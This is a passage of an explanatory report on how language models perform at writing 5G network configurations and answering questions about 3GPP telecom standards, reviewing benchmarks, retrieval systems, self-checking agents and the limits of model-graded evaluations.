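```

Type 1 is the standard code for mobile broadband, and the ID distinguishes this slice from others of the same type. Traffic goes to the data network, and each device gets its internet address from the pool.

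A real network slice needs configuration entries in many places. *AICOM*, by Veronese, Zhang and colleagues, describes a system that the French operator Orange developed with Université Paris-Saclay. The slice requests in the paper involve the core functions that register phones, set up data sessions, carry the data, select slices and apply policies, as well as the directory of functions and the subscriber database. The slice's ID has to match wherever it appears.

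Systems also load configurations in different ways. AICOM writes new settings to a central store that keeps every earlier version, and separate software copies them to the running core functions, which took about 70 seconds in Orange's tests. Production systems usually load changes through NETCONF, a protocol for managing configuration, with schemas written in the YANG language, according to *Config But Verify! ReGeNet* (Zilberman, Krief and colleagues, 2026). With NETCONF, a device can validate a configuration on request before applying it, and can automatically undo a change that isn't confirmed.

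### Three faulty versions of the file

Suppose the operator's voice service already uses the address pool 10.45.0.0/16. Each row below changes one line of the correct file.

| Faulty line | What is wrong | What software needs in order to notice |
|---|---|---|
| `type 1` | The colon is missing, so the file is unreadable | The file |
| `data_network: internet` | The name is valid, but the video would cross the public internet | The file, plus the operator's policy written as a testable rule |
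| `address_pool: 10.45.128.0/17` | The range lies inside the voice service's pool | The configuration of every other service, and a model of how they interact |

Any YAML parser rejects the line without a colon, and a schema check would reject a speed written as a word or a setting that doesn't exist. But `internet` passes both checks because it is a real data network that other customers use. Software can catch this mistake only if someone has given it a rule such as "emergency services may use only private data networks". Here the engineer mentioned the restriction, but in practice it may be in a contract or known only to a colleague who is away.

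The overlapping address pool is the hardest mistake to catch, because the ambulance slice would pass any test run on it alone. Its range, 10.45.128.0/17, is the upper half of the voice service's 10.45.0.0/16, and when two ranges match a destination, routers choose the narrower one. If the two services share routers, traffic for every voice customer with an address in that half would go to the ambulance slice, and their calls would fail. The mistake shows up only when the configuration is checked against another file, which the model may never have seen.

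*Intent Translation for IoT* (2026), a draft from the IETF, which standardises internet protocols, describes a related problem. A policy can satisfy the schema even though its parts contradict one another, which the draft calls a "structural-semantic gap". Orange's experiments suggest that this gap now matters more than bad structure. Veronese and colleagues asked three models to create a slice, wording the request in ten styles, from short and clear to rambling or uncertain.

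| Outcome, as a share of all attempts | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3-32B | Llama3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct configuration | 66.3% | 96.3% | 67.3% |
| Asked for more information | 30.2% | 0.7% | 3.3% |
| Mistook the request for another operation | 0.4% | 2.6% | 4.7% |
| Wrong structure | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Right structure, but inconsistent or not what the user asked for | 3.1% | 0% | 24.7% |

Gemini and Llama have almost the same success rate but would be very different to work with. Gemini mostly failed by asking a question, which takes an engineer a minute to answer, while Llama mostly failed by producing a well-structured file with the wrong contents. Veronese and colleagues point out that operators would rather have no action than an incorrect configuration, and they estimate that Gemini's success rate would pass 96% once users answered its questions.

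### The arithmetic of length

Configurations are long, and one wrong setting can be enough to break a service. Suppose a change contains 50 settings that all have to be right, and a model gets each one right with probability 0.99. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole change is right is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605, or about 60%.

If a configuration change involves 50 settings and errors are independent, a model that gets each setting right 99% of the time would get the whole change right about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605), failing on about two changes in five. At 99.9% accuracy per setting, it would get about 95% of changes right (0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.951). With 200 settings, the success rates would be about 13% and 82%.

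Independence means that a mistake in one setting doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. This often fails, because a model that misreads the request will get several settings wrong together. When errors cluster this way, more files are entirely correct for the same accuracy per setting. At an accuracy of 0.99, 99% of files would be correct if all the errors fell in the same few files, but only 50% would be if no file had more than one error. At 0.999, the limits are 99.9% and 95%, so the assumption hardly matters.

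Settings also differ in difficulty. A model can copy an operator's network code straight from the request, but it must work out a base station's carrier frequency so that it falls on a permitted grid. Suppose 45 of the 50 settings are certain to be right and the other five each have a 0.9 chance. The average chance per setting is still 0.99, and the whole file is right 59% of the time, almost the same as before. Here, though, an operator who knew which five settings were risky could have ordinary software calculate them.

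The calculation also treats each setting as right or wrong by itself. The ambulance slice's address pool is wrong only because of the addresses the voice service uses, so measuring per-setting accuracy on isolated files would miss the error.

### TeleYAML

TeleYAML is the mobile industry's own test of writing network configurations. According to GSMA (2025), it has 300 samples about the 5G core. In 200 of them the model must turn a plain request into YAML, and in the other 100 it must write slice configurations. The requests cover setting up core functions, adding subscribers and deploying slices. In October 2025, GPT-5 scored 27.07 and Grok-4-fast 26.67, and most models scored between 25 and 30. By comparison, GPT-5 scored 80 on TeleLogs.

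A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, compared each answer with a reference solution and graded it from 1 to 10 on correctness, completeness, fit with the request and quality of reasoning. Nobody loaded the files into a network, so a score of 27 doesn't mean that 27% of them would have worked. GSMA's account doesn't explain how the grades became scores like 27.07. GPT-OSS-120B was also one of the models tested, and it ranked well below GPT-5 on the leaderboard as a whole (49.71 against 65.55).

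GSMA takes the narrow spread of scores as a sign that larger models gain little without training on telecom schemas. That may be right, but similar scores from strong and weak models may also mean that the test is a poor measure. For example, if the reference follows a particular schema that the prompt doesn't give, every model would lose marks for the same reason.

The leaderboard has no newer score to settle the question. GSMA's current suite of seven benchmarks doesn't include TeleYAML. AT&T's OTel 2.0 model averaged 91.74% on the leaderboard, according to GSMA Intelligence's *AT&T charts a new course with OTel 2.0*, but that average includes no test of writing configurations.

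GSMA now also offers a sandbox containing a complete software 5G network, in which an agent can change real network functions and measure the result. *A Framework to Evaluate LLM Agents for Network Configuration* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar approach that tests configurations in an emulator. Such tests would show directly whether a configuration works, which a judge can only estimate from the text.

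### Giving the model instructions

The amount of help a model gets can matter more than the choice of model. In another of Orange's experiments, Veronese and colleagues asked for a change to a data network's name, which required consistent edits in several functions of an open-source 5G core. They compared ordinary automation, which follows a fixed workflow, with two agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One agent had only the request, while the other also had written instructions for carrying out the change. They ran each method 100 times.

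| | Fixed workflow | Agent with the request only | Agent with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the change | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Functions configured correctly | 100% | 44% | 100% |
| Average time | 58 seconds | – | 81 seconds |
| Model cost per change | $0.003 | – | $0.005 |

The agent without instructions never finished, but on average it configured almost half the functions correctly. On a live network, a partial change could be worse than none. If the function that sets up data sessions uses the new name and the subscriber database still has the old one, phones may be unable to connect. An operator needs the loading step to apply either the whole change or none of it.

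The agent with instructions did no better than the fixed workflow, took longer and cost more. An agent therefore adds little when executing changes that an operator makes often. It may have an advantage on requests that nobody has written a workflow for, but nobody has written instructions for those requests either. Veronese and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and use agents only where fixed logic can't resolve a request.

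### Writing the file in blocks

Dividing a configuration into parts makes its length less of a problem. *RAG-driven Multi-Agent LLM Framework with Task Decomposition for Beyond 5G Auto-Configuration* (Sarıdaş, Salan and colleagues, 2026) tests this on base stations. The system retrieves similar examples from 37 working base station files. It also retrieves a description of each mandatory setting, including its permitted range and its dependence on other settings. Separate agents then write separate blocks of the file. A second group of agents checks each block and reports any faulty setting, why it is wrong and a suggested correction. The system rewrites only the faulty blocks and repeats the check until it finds no more errors. A person approves the commands that start the base station.

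The arithmetic above shows why this should help. Suppose a checker never makes a mistake and the model gets one chance to rewrite what the checker rejects. With 50 settings, each with a 0.99 chance of being right, rewriting the whole file raises the chance of success from 60% to only about 84%, because the rewrite can introduce errors in settings that were right before. If the file is split into five blocks of ten settings that are checked and rewritten separately, each block is right 90% of the time at first and 99% after one rewrite, so the whole file is right about 96% of the time.

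Sarıdaş and colleagues generated 2,000 configurations from ten requests, half in one pass and half in blocks. Each request named five settings, such as the radio band and the network code, and the model had to supply the rest. They counted a configuration as successful if it matched the request and a simulated base station started with it without errors. Writing and checking in blocks succeeded 94.4% of the time. They call this a 22.7% improvement over writing the file in one pass without a check, which would have succeeded about 77% of the time, or 72% if they mean percentage points. The average time rose from 46 seconds for one pass with a check to 80 seconds for blocks with a check.

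The kinds of remaining errors varied by method. The table gives each kind's share of the errors, not how often the method failed.

| Method | Syntax errors | Duplicated settings | Invalid values |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 7.66% | 0.45% | 91.89% |
| Blocks | 29.73% | 35.14% | 35.14% |
| One pass, then check | 17.86% | 0% | 82.14% |
| Blocks, then check | 0.55% | 0% | 99.45% |

Splitting a configuration into blocks can introduce errors where the blocks join, since two agents may write the same setting or leave a bracket open. These errors are visible in the text, and the check removes almost all of them. The remaining errors are nearly always invalid values, such as a number that is plausible by itself but doesn't fit the other settings.

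One request was difficult for every method. Its success rate was 39% in one pass and 47% in blocks. Checking raised these rates to 89% and 88%, so working in blocks did not improve the final result. Sarıdaş and colleagues suspect the difficulty came from a conflict between their instructions, the retrieved examples and what the model had learned in training.

These are good results for a model that an operator can run on its own server (GPT-OSS-120B, which also judged TeleYAML). But the test covered one base station in a simulator, with examples from the same software's official repository. The simulation had no other customers whose service a bad file could break, so the test couldn't detect a mistake like the overlapping address pool.

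### What self-correction fixes and what it leaves

In the base station system, a model checks the kind of work it also produces. Zilberman and colleagues tested this approach more directly on ten tasks adapted from certification exercises for engineers who work with Cisco equipment. One agent changed the network, and a second agent using the same model reviewed the change and sent back corrections until the two agreed.

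In one example, a manager wants three more workstations in a lab where every port on the switch is in use. The first agent proposes connecting them directly to the department's router. The reviewing agent notes that this breaks good design practice and recommends adding another switch, and the first agent accepts. Review by a second agent can therefore catch a configuration that is valid but violates policy, at least when the policy is common knowledge in networking.

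On average, though, the benefit depended on the model. Review raised the quality score of GPT-4.1-mini, which answers without a separate reasoning stage, by 0.99 points, enough to match the reasoning model o4-mini working alone. Review lowered o4-mini's score by 0.19 points, which is not a significant difference. Some reviews lowered the score of individual answers. Zilberman and colleagues attribute a quarter of these cases to inconsistent grading by the judge, GPT-4o, so the measurements are noisy. They connect the result to earlier research in which models could not reliably improve their answers without outside information.

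This may explain why checking worked so much better for Sarıdaş and colleagues. Their model also reasons before it answers, but their checking agents could compare the file with a list of permitted ranges and dependencies, while the reviewer in the Cisco tasks had general instructions. *MeshAgent*, a method published by Microsoft, goes further. It extracts from sample requests the rules that must always hold, then uses them to guide and validate what the model writes. Its developers report better accuracy on three network management applications.

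Even a very good checker may not be enough for an agent to produce a correct configuration. Veronese and colleagues gave an agent a slice request with no prior instructions, checked its answer against the complete set of rules for slices, and had it revise its approach after each failure. It reached a correct configuration within ten tries in 70% of the tests, and half of the tests took fewer than five. They also report about 95% success within ten tries, but this doesn't match their own count. It appears to come from a curve fitted to the average share of the configuration that was correct.

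Self-correction therefore works best on errors visible in the file, such as broken syntax, duplicates and missing mandatory settings, and on values that break a rule the checker has been given. It helps less when the model misreads the request, because a reviewer that uses the same model may misread it in the same way. If neither agent has seen the voice service's address pool, more rounds of review won't reveal the overlap.

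### Repairing a broken network

Repair tasks test whether a model can change an existing configuration without damaging the parts that work. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues, April 2026) introduced one such test, Cornetto. Earlier tests, such as NetConfEval (2024), used small networks and indirect measures of success. Cornetto's networks have 20 to 754 devices and about 16,000 lines of configuration on average.

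The researchers took real network maps, generated a working configuration for each, and then planted faults from a list of 27 types. Many are very small edits. In a route filter, which controls which destinations a network announces to its neighbours, changing `permit` to `deny` withdraws routes that the neighbours need. Removing the filter announces internal addresses to outsiders. Both faulty versions are still valid configuration. On average, the faults changed 0.44% of the lines but 6.8% of the network's forwarding behaviour, and in the worst case almost half of it.

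In each of the 231 scenarios, a model receives the network map, the faulty configuration and a list of what no longer works, such as "traffic from router A cannot reach this destination". The model must name the faulty routers, explain the cause and write the repair. Batfish, a network analysis program, then calculates how traffic would flow. The results below are for the five models that repaired the most scenarios. The percentages for restored and newly broken behaviour are both shares of all behaviour that was broken before or after the repair.

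| Model | Behaviour restored | Behaviour newly broken | Scenarios fully repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.8% | 8.6% | 25.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.2% | 3.5% | 24.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.4% | 11.3% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 45.4% | 5.3% | 22.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.2% | 13.9% | 18.6% |

The best model restored everything without breaking anything else in about a quarter of scenarios. The models that restored the most behaviour did not always cause the fewest new failures. In a scenario with 1,500 broken properties, which is about average, GPT-5.2 would break roughly 140 properties that had worked before the repair, and Claude Opus 4.5 would break about 55. An engineer who checked only whether the original complaint had gone away would miss these new failures.

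Models often found the fault but still wrote a bad repair. A similar gap between diagnosis and solution generation appeared in TeleCom-Bench. When a scenario had several faults, models tended to stop after finding some of them. The stronger models did better when given the whole network's configuration than when given only the faulty files, even though most of the whole configuration was irrelevant. This is consistent with the address pool example, in which the evidence of a mistake was in another service's configuration.

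Cornetto's repair tasks are harder than the work on most days in a network operations center. In 150 of the 231 scenarios, the network has two to eight faults at once. The models had one attempt at each repair and no tool to test it. All nine models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher. But the test gives the models an exact list of symptoms, which real staff rarely have, and it doesn't check whether the repaired network would survive a broken link. Protogeros and colleagues conclude that automated repair needs a separate program to verify each proposed change before it goes live, and that the model should try again if a change fails this check.

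Meta already combines models with separate checks on its own network. *Intent-Driven Network Management with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Wang, Lin et al., 2025) describes Confucius, a framework that had been in operation for two years and supported more than 60 applications. Confucius breaks a management task into a graph of smaller steps, calls Meta's existing tools to carry them out, and uses the validation methods Meta's engineers already relied on, along with its own tests for unintended side effects. Meta's experience is evidence that a large company can use such a system routinely with those checks in place, but it doesn't show how often the model's proposals would have caused damage without them.

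## Answering questions about telecom standards

Checking worked well in the base station experiment because the checker had a list of permitted values. For mobile equipment, many such limits come from 3GPP specifications, which also define the messages that phones and networks exchange. Some engineers now ask a language model about these documents instead of reading them. A wrong answer may do no harm for months, until a product built on it connects to another company's equipment.

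### How the specifications are written

The collection of 3GPP specifications is very large. In *DeepSpecs*, Manvattira, Xu and colleagues (2025) gathered 2,137 documents from Releases 17 and 18 alone for a question-answering system. One of them, TS 38.331, defines the messages that control a phone's radio connection and has more than a thousand pages, according to *Semantics Over Syntax* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

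When a condition already appears in another clause, often in a different document, drafters of telecom standards cite that clause by number instead of repeating the condition. For example, TS 38.211 may define a radio feature and leave the conditions for using it to TS 38.214. A reader who stops at TS 38.211 gets an accurate definition but misses the conditions.

Many of the numbers in telecom standards are in tables. Ezzakri, Piovesan and colleagues (2026), in *TeleTables*, extracted 2,220 tables from 13 specifications and found that 28% had headers on more than one level and 38% had footnotes that qualify the values. For example, a table in a 3GPP report on satellite links lists the longest delay that the radio path can add to a round trip as 541.46 milliseconds in one column and 270.73 in the next. The first figure applies to a satellite that only relays the signal, and the second to one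 that also processes it. Another row, on how fast the delay changes, assumes a phone travelling at 1,200 km/h, but this assumption appears only in a footnote.

Small words also matter in a specification, where "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. Equipment can ignore a "should" and still comply, but not a "shall". A paraphrase easily loses the difference, because in everyday English "the phone should end the call" could express either a requirement or a recommendation. Many optional fields in TS 38.331 also have a one-letter "Need code", which prescribes what the phone does when a message leaves the field out. Under Need M the phone keeps the last value it received, and under Need R it deletes that value.

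The text also changes from one Release to the next. Each Change Request contains a summary of the change, the reason for it and the consequences of not approving it. The amended specification contains only the new wording, so a reader can't tell from the clause why it changed.

### From a question to an answer

Most assistants for this work use RAG. The software first converts the specifications to text and cuts them into passages. The simplest method cuts after a fixed number of words, which can separate a table from its header or a requirement from the sentence that limits it. (Rules on which documents people may feed to AI tools are discussed in the next section.)

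A second program turns each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages about similar subjects have similar embeddings. It does the same with the engineer's question, then finds the passages with the closest embeddings. Many systems also run a keyword search. Neither method is good at telling Releases apart. Two versions of a clause that differ by one word have almost the same embedding and keywords, so which one ranks first is close to random.

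The model typically receives only the five or ten top-ranked passages. If the database holds four Releases, copies of the same clause can take four of five places. That leaves little room for any clause that one refers to, which may rank low anyway because it shares few words with the question. *Telco-oRAG* (Bornea, Ayed and colleagues, 2025) adds a step that predicts which part of the 3GPP collection a question belongs to. This narrows the search but doesn't by itself pick the Release.

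Finally, the model writes an answer from the passages. It may combine text from two Releases, change a "shall" to a "should", or fill a gap from its training data, which mixes whatever versions of the standard were on the internet when the data was collected.

### An answer from the wrong Release

One such mistake, involving Need codes, can be traced all the way to a product. The field and Change Request in this example are invented.

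Suppose a field in a control message tells a phone to raise its transmit power by 3 decibels, which doubles it. In Release 17 the field has Need M, so the phone keeps the extra power until another message changes it. Operators find that phones keep boosting their signal after moving close to an antenna. 3GPP approves a Change Request that gives the field Need R in Release 18. A base station can then switch off the boost by leaving out the field.

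An engineer at a phone maker, working on a Release 18 product, asks an assistant what the phone does when a message omits the power field, but she doesn't specify the release. The assistant's database holds the Release 17 and Release 18 copies of the relevant clause, which differ by one letter, and the search ranks the Release 17 copy first. The assistant replies that the phone keeps the last value, and cites the clause.

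The engineer opens the cited file and finds the clause with the wording the assistant gave. The clause has the same number in both Releases, so she would notice the mistake only by checking the version of the file. The version is hard to read from the file name. The name for version 18.3.0 of TS 23.548, for example, ends in "i30", where "i" stands for 18.

She writes the software accordingly. When a Release 18 base station drops the field to end the boost, the phone continues at twice the intended power, drains its battery faster and interferes with other phones. The message was valid, so neither side records an error. The company's own tests might also miss the problem if the colleague who wrote them asked the same assistant and relied on the same misreading. The fault would appear when the phone connected to another supplier's base station, and correcting it could mean updating phones that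 customers had already bought.

Phones can also fail more abruptly. Huang and colleagues crashed the modems of some commercial phones by sending control messages that had the correct format but broke a rule in the specifications, such as a required match between two fields. The confirmed flaws affect 64 chipset models and more than 542 smartphone models. Language models did not cause these flaws, but the flaws show that engineers already miss rules of this kind and that a missed rule can disable a phone.

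Always retrieving the latest Release would prevent the engineer's mistake but cause a different one. If an operator whose network runs Release 16 asked whether it could offer a feature introduced in Release 18, the assistant would answer yes, and the operator would plan a service that its equipment can't provide. A correct answer depends on which Release the question is about, and often only the person asking can supply that.

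### Ericsson's 2024 study

Karapantelakis, Thakur and colleagues (2024) ran one of the first broad tests at Ericsson, described in *Using Large Language Models to Understand Telecom Standards*. They gave several models more than 4,000 questions about 3GPP documents, and GPT-4 graded the replies against reference answers. The two best models, the 180-billion-parameter Falcon and Ericsson's much smaller TeleRoBERTa, got 92% to 96% right. Karapantelakis and colleagues concluded that models could be credible reference assistants for 3GPP documents.

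The test was easier than an engineer's work because TeleRoBERTa didn't have to find the right clause among thousands or choose between Releases. It was given a paragraph with each question and had to mark the words in the paragraph that answered the question.

The researchers also read the wrong answers and found most of the problems that later work has measured. One model expanded HSS, the Home Subscriber Server (a subscriber database in the core network), as "Home Security Solution". Models had trouble following references to other documents. They also seemed to guess whether a parameter was mandatory or optional, which the specifications give in a table, and their answers changed from one run to the next.

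Karapantelakis and colleagues then selected a small set of questions that showed these problems. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model got 56% of them right. Its score rose to 64% after they rewrote the tables as sentences, spelled out abbreviations, added the documents that the specifications refer to, and fine-tuned the model. Scores in the 2024 study were therefore high on plain questions and much lower on questions that involved tables, references and jargon. The models were weak by current standards, and later tests measure how much of this gap remains.

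### Finding the right passages

*TelcoAI* (2026), by Ghosh, Liu and colleagues at AWS and the French operator Bouygues Telecom, changes most of the steps in ordinary RAG. It splits documents at their section headings and stores the Release, specification number and version with each passage. It also has a model describe each table and diagram in words so the search can find them.

A model splits each question into up to three smaller ones and suggests follow-up searches. One example question is what changed in the interfaces of TS 23.558 between Releases 17 and 18, and between 18 and 19. The model also extracts the Releases and the specification number from the question. The system fetches the 40 best matches, drops those from other Releases or specifications, re-ranks the rest and gives the top five to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which writes the answer.

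Experts wrote 41 test questions covering Releases 16 to 19. The researchers measured recall, the share of the points in the expert's answer that also appear in the system's answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a recall of 0.42 without documents. The researchers then started with ordinary RAG and added one component at a time.

| Component added | Recall |
|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 0.63 |
| Cutting documents at section headings | 0.72 |
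| Splitting and rewording the question | 0.74 |
| Finding subsections, then adding the sections around them | 0.75 |
| Keyword search alongside embeddings | 0.78 |
| Re-ranking the results | 0.79 |
| Filtering by Release and specification | 0.82 |
| Giving the model the diagrams | 0.87 |

The biggest gain came from following the structure of the documents. Most of the other changes are too small to interpret, because with 41 questions, a change of 0.02 is less than one question. The size of each gain also depends on the order in which the researchers added the components.

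The Release filter deserves more attention than its 0.03 suggests, because only 15% of the test questions, about six, compared versions. The filter works only if the question names a Release, which the phone engineer's question didn't. It also runs after the search, so it keeps nothing if none of the 40 best matches comes from the right Release. Ghosh and colleagues list better comparison between versions as future work.

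An answer can also be right for reasons that an engineer can't check. The passages that the system retrieved contained 83% of the expert's points, while its answers contained 87%. Some of the correct points must therefore have come from elsewhere, perhaps from the diagrams or the model's training. On questions that needed several documents, 5% of the system's claims counted as hallucinations. If such errors were independent, an answer with ten claims would have about a 40% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

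### Following references and changes

DeepSpecs, a system that Manvattira and colleagues built at the University of California, Los Angeles, follows cross-references in telecom standards. After an ordinary search, it scans the retrieved passages for phrases such as "see clause 5.1.6.4 of TS 38.214", looks up each cited clause by number, and repeats the process if that clause refers to others.

DeepSpecs tests this step on cross-references that a reader would need to understand the original passage, selected from 903 in ten Release 18 specifications. It retrieved 71% of them, while an earlier RAG system for 3GPP, which relied on similarity and keywords, retrieved 23%. The citations are written in a regular form, so a simple pattern search found most of what the earlier system missed. But four out of five passages that DeepSpecs returned were not on the list of useful ones, so the model has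 to sort through a lot of irrelevant text.

A clause usually keeps its number from one Release to the next, so the number alone doesn't identify the Release. A system that followed references by clause number could start in the right Release and end in the wrong one unless it also matched the version.

DeepSpecs uses two more databases to answer questions about how the standards change over time. One lists every line that differs between successive versions of a clause, and the other contains 997 approved Change Requests from Releases 17 and 18. When asked about a change, DeepSpecs first retrieves the altered lines, then the Change Requests for that specification, which give the reason.

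The researchers had a language model write 350 questions from these Change Requests, most of them asking why a requirement had changed, and reviewed each one by hand. A language model then compared each system's answers with those from GPT-4o working without documents. DeepSpecs, also running on GPT-4o, won 77% of its comparisons, and the earlier RAG system won 59%. When the graders used a 5-point scale, DeepSpecs averaged 3.05, the earlier system 2.48 and GPT-4o alone 2.26.

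DeepSpecs had an advantage because its database contained the same Change Requests that the questions came from, so an average of about 3 out of 5 is modest. The questions also differ from the one the phone engineer needed to ask. She wanted to know the current rule and didn't know it had changed. DeepSpecs might have helped her by flagging the altered line without being asked, but the test doesn't cover that.

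### Reading the tables

TeleTables tests a model's memory of a table separately from its ability to read it, while other tests mix the two. Ezzakri and colleagues at Huawei had models write questions about tables from Releases 18 and 19 of the 3GPP standards. Eight people with experience of the standards then reviewed the questions, leaving 500 multiple-choice items. Half need several steps, such as adding up entries or comparing rows.

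In the first experiment, the prompt named the table and the document but didn't include them. In the second, it included the table, to simulate a perfect search. Each model answered every question 16 times, and a question counts as correct in the scores below if the model's most common answer was right.

| Model | Without the table | With the table | With the table, difficult half |
|---|---|---|---|
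| Llama3.1-8B | 17.0% | 62.6% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.0% | 49.4% | 33.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on 3GPP material | 58.0% | 65.0% | 45.2% |
| Llama3.3-70B | 34.8% | 82.4% | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 35.0% | 85.6% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | 39.4% | 92.6% | 86.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (reasoning) | 40.6% | 91.8% | 85.2% |

Ezzakri and colleagues report an average accuracy of roughly 35% without the table. That figure seems to include the fine-tuned model, and the 14 general models average 33%. The published examples have five options, so guessing would give 20%. An engineer who asks an open model for a value in a 3GPP table without supplying the table should expect a wrong answer more often than not.

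The fine-tuned model recalled more than models 17 times its size, but read tables much worse than the reasoning models. Its training material had included the test's tables in other exercises, so it had already seen the answers in some form when it scored 58%. For looking up values, supplying the table to a strong general model worked far better.

Even with the table, accuracy varied with the type of question and the table's size and format. On single attempts, Qwen3-32B got 94.7% of direct lookups right, whereas the models in Ericsson's 2024 study seemed to guess when an answer was in a table. Qwen3-32B got 62.5% right when the answer had to meet several conditions at once. Engineers often ask such questions, because a limit may apply only to a certain frequency band, channel width and type of base station. Accuracy was 100% on small tables and 88% on large ones. One model scored 85.6% when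 it received tables as HTML, the markup used for web pages, and 77.2% when it received them as images.

These scores assume that the search always finds the right table. If it found the table four times out of five, and the model otherwise answered from memory, the overall score would be roughly

0.8 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.40 ≈ 0.82.

In practice the result could be lower, because a failed search usually returns a similar table rather than an empty page. The same table from an older Release would be especially easy to mistake for the right one.

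### TeleQnA and 3GPP-TSG

The mobile industry's most quoted scores come from two other tests. TeleQnA has 10,000 multiple-choice questions generated from research papers, standards and other technical sources. 3GPP-TSG has 3,780 samples, according to GSMA. Powell explains that in this test a model reads an excerpt from a 3GPP document and names the working group responsible for it. This skill is useful for sending a question to the right part of the collection, but a model could name every group correctly and still misstate what an excerpt requires.

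GSMA's *Open Telco Leaderboard Dataset* gives these scores from January 2026, based on 1,000 TeleQnA questions and 100 3GPP-TSG excerpts.

| Model | TeleQnA | 3GPP-TSG |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.6 | 63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.6 | 54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.1 | 55 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 37 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78.3 | 25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 52.2 | 45 |

The standard error is about one point on TeleQnA and five on 3GPP-TSG, so the top three models are effectively tied on TeleQnA, and even the ten-point gap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini on 3GPP-TSG could be due to chance. GPT-5-mini's TeleQnA score looks like the result of a fault in the test run, because it is 26 points below that of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model that did worse than GPT-5-mini on 3GPP-TSG and fault diagnosis. Scores also vary with how people run the tests. In *Questions about this leaderboard*,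 the user htkong asked why GPT-5 had quite different results on two Open Telco leaderboards.

GPT-OSS-120B, which appears in both this table and the previous one, scored 79% on TeleQnA but 41% on TeleTables, although both tests use multiple-choice questions and it answered both without a source document or table. Much of TeleQnA covers general telecom knowledge found in textbooks and on many websites, while exact values from 3GPP tables appear in few places outside the specifications. Ezzakri and colleagues point out that models score lowest on TeleQnA's questions about standards, so an overall score of 84% doesn't mean that a model answers 84% of questions about specifications correctly.

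Models have improved since January. GSMA's *Open Telco Leaderboard Scores* now covers 83 models on seven tests, and a specialised model, TelecomGPT-R1, has taken first place, according to Middle East AI News' *Khalifa University built AI model tops global telco leaderboard*. *Telcos step up to the AI model challenge* (Pearce, 2026) reports that Naresh Chouhan of GSMA's AI team sees progress in the leading general models but says they still don't perform well in telecom settings. In November 2026, GSMA announced TelcoRetrieve, a contest with €25,000 in prizes for systems that tie their answers to source documents. TeleSemana's *GSMA lanza dos concursos de inteligencia artificial para estándares y redes* (2026) notes that a technical answer can depend on the version of the standard.

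### Why multiple-choice scores look better than the answers

A multiple-choice question is easier for a model to answer because one of the options is always right, and the model can often find it by rejecting the others. Engineers ask questions without listing options, and the right answer may be "it depends on the Release", which the tests rarely offer as a choice.

Guessing also raises the score. With five options, a model that has learned a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/5. GPT-OSS-120B got 38.2% on TeleTables with a single attempt and no table, which corresponds to a *k* of about 0.23. If the questions were open-ended, the model would give confident, wrong values for most of the remaining 77%.

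The scores for consistent answers are also higher because they come from a vote among 16 replies, whereas an engineer normally asks once. Without the table, the fine-tuned Qwen model scored 58.0% by vote but 50.5% on single attempts.

How researchers select questions can also make a test easier. TeleTables kept a simpler question only if a checking model picked the right option from the table in at least three out of four tries. It dropped a difficult question if the checking model never got it right, on the assumption that the question was faulty. This removes many bad questions, but also good ones that are too hard for the checking model. Human reviewers still rejected 595 of the 1,412 remaining questions, including one in which three of the five options were equally correct.

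Multiple-choice tests can also hide differences between systems. Ghosh and colleagues tested TelcoAI on 100 such questions about 3GPP specifications, and it scored 93%, while the earlier RAG system, using the same model, scored 92%. On the experts' open questions, TelcoAI had a recall of 0.87, compared with 0.75 for the earlier system.

### What a model can miss when it grades answers

Answers to open-ended questions need a grader, and researchers mostly use another language model because experts are expensive. Manvattira and colleagues had experts re-judge 144 comparisons made by a model grader, and the experts agreed with it in 92.4% of them. Most disagreements involved answers of similar quality. This is good evidence that the grader can pick the better of two answers, but the better answer can still be wrong. GPT-4.1 without any documents beat GPT-4o in 87% of comparisons on practical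 5G questions, which gives little indication of how many of its answers an engineer could safely use.

The instructions asked the grader to consider accuracy and also how well each answer explained its reasoning. Manvattira and colleagues warn that such graders can reward fluent and plausible text. An assistant that gave the phone engineer the Release 17 rule and clearly explained why phones keep their settings might score well.

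Recall, the measure used for TelcoAI, has a different weakness in that it doesn't penalise false detail. Ghosh and colleagues chose it because the experts' answers were short and the system's were long, and they didn't want to penalise useful detail. But if the expert's answer is "the phone deletes the stored value", a reply that includes this statement and adds two invented exceptions gets full marks. Recall also counts every point equally. An answer that includes seven of an expert's eight points has a recall of 0.875, whether the missing point is background or the condition under which the rule applies.

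The grader can only be as precise as the reference answer. If the reference uses "should" for a phone behavior that the specification makes mandatory with "shall", a reply with the same mistake will look correct. If the reference doesn't name a Release, the grader has no basis for marking down a reply that describes an older one.

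## Drafting and negotiating standards

A mistake in a specification can reach every manufacturer that follows it, whereas a company that misreads the specification builds one faulty product. Delegates, most of whom work for equipment makers, chip makers and operators, write and negotiate the text. Some delegates now use language models to read other companies' proposals and draft their own.

### From a proposal to a clause

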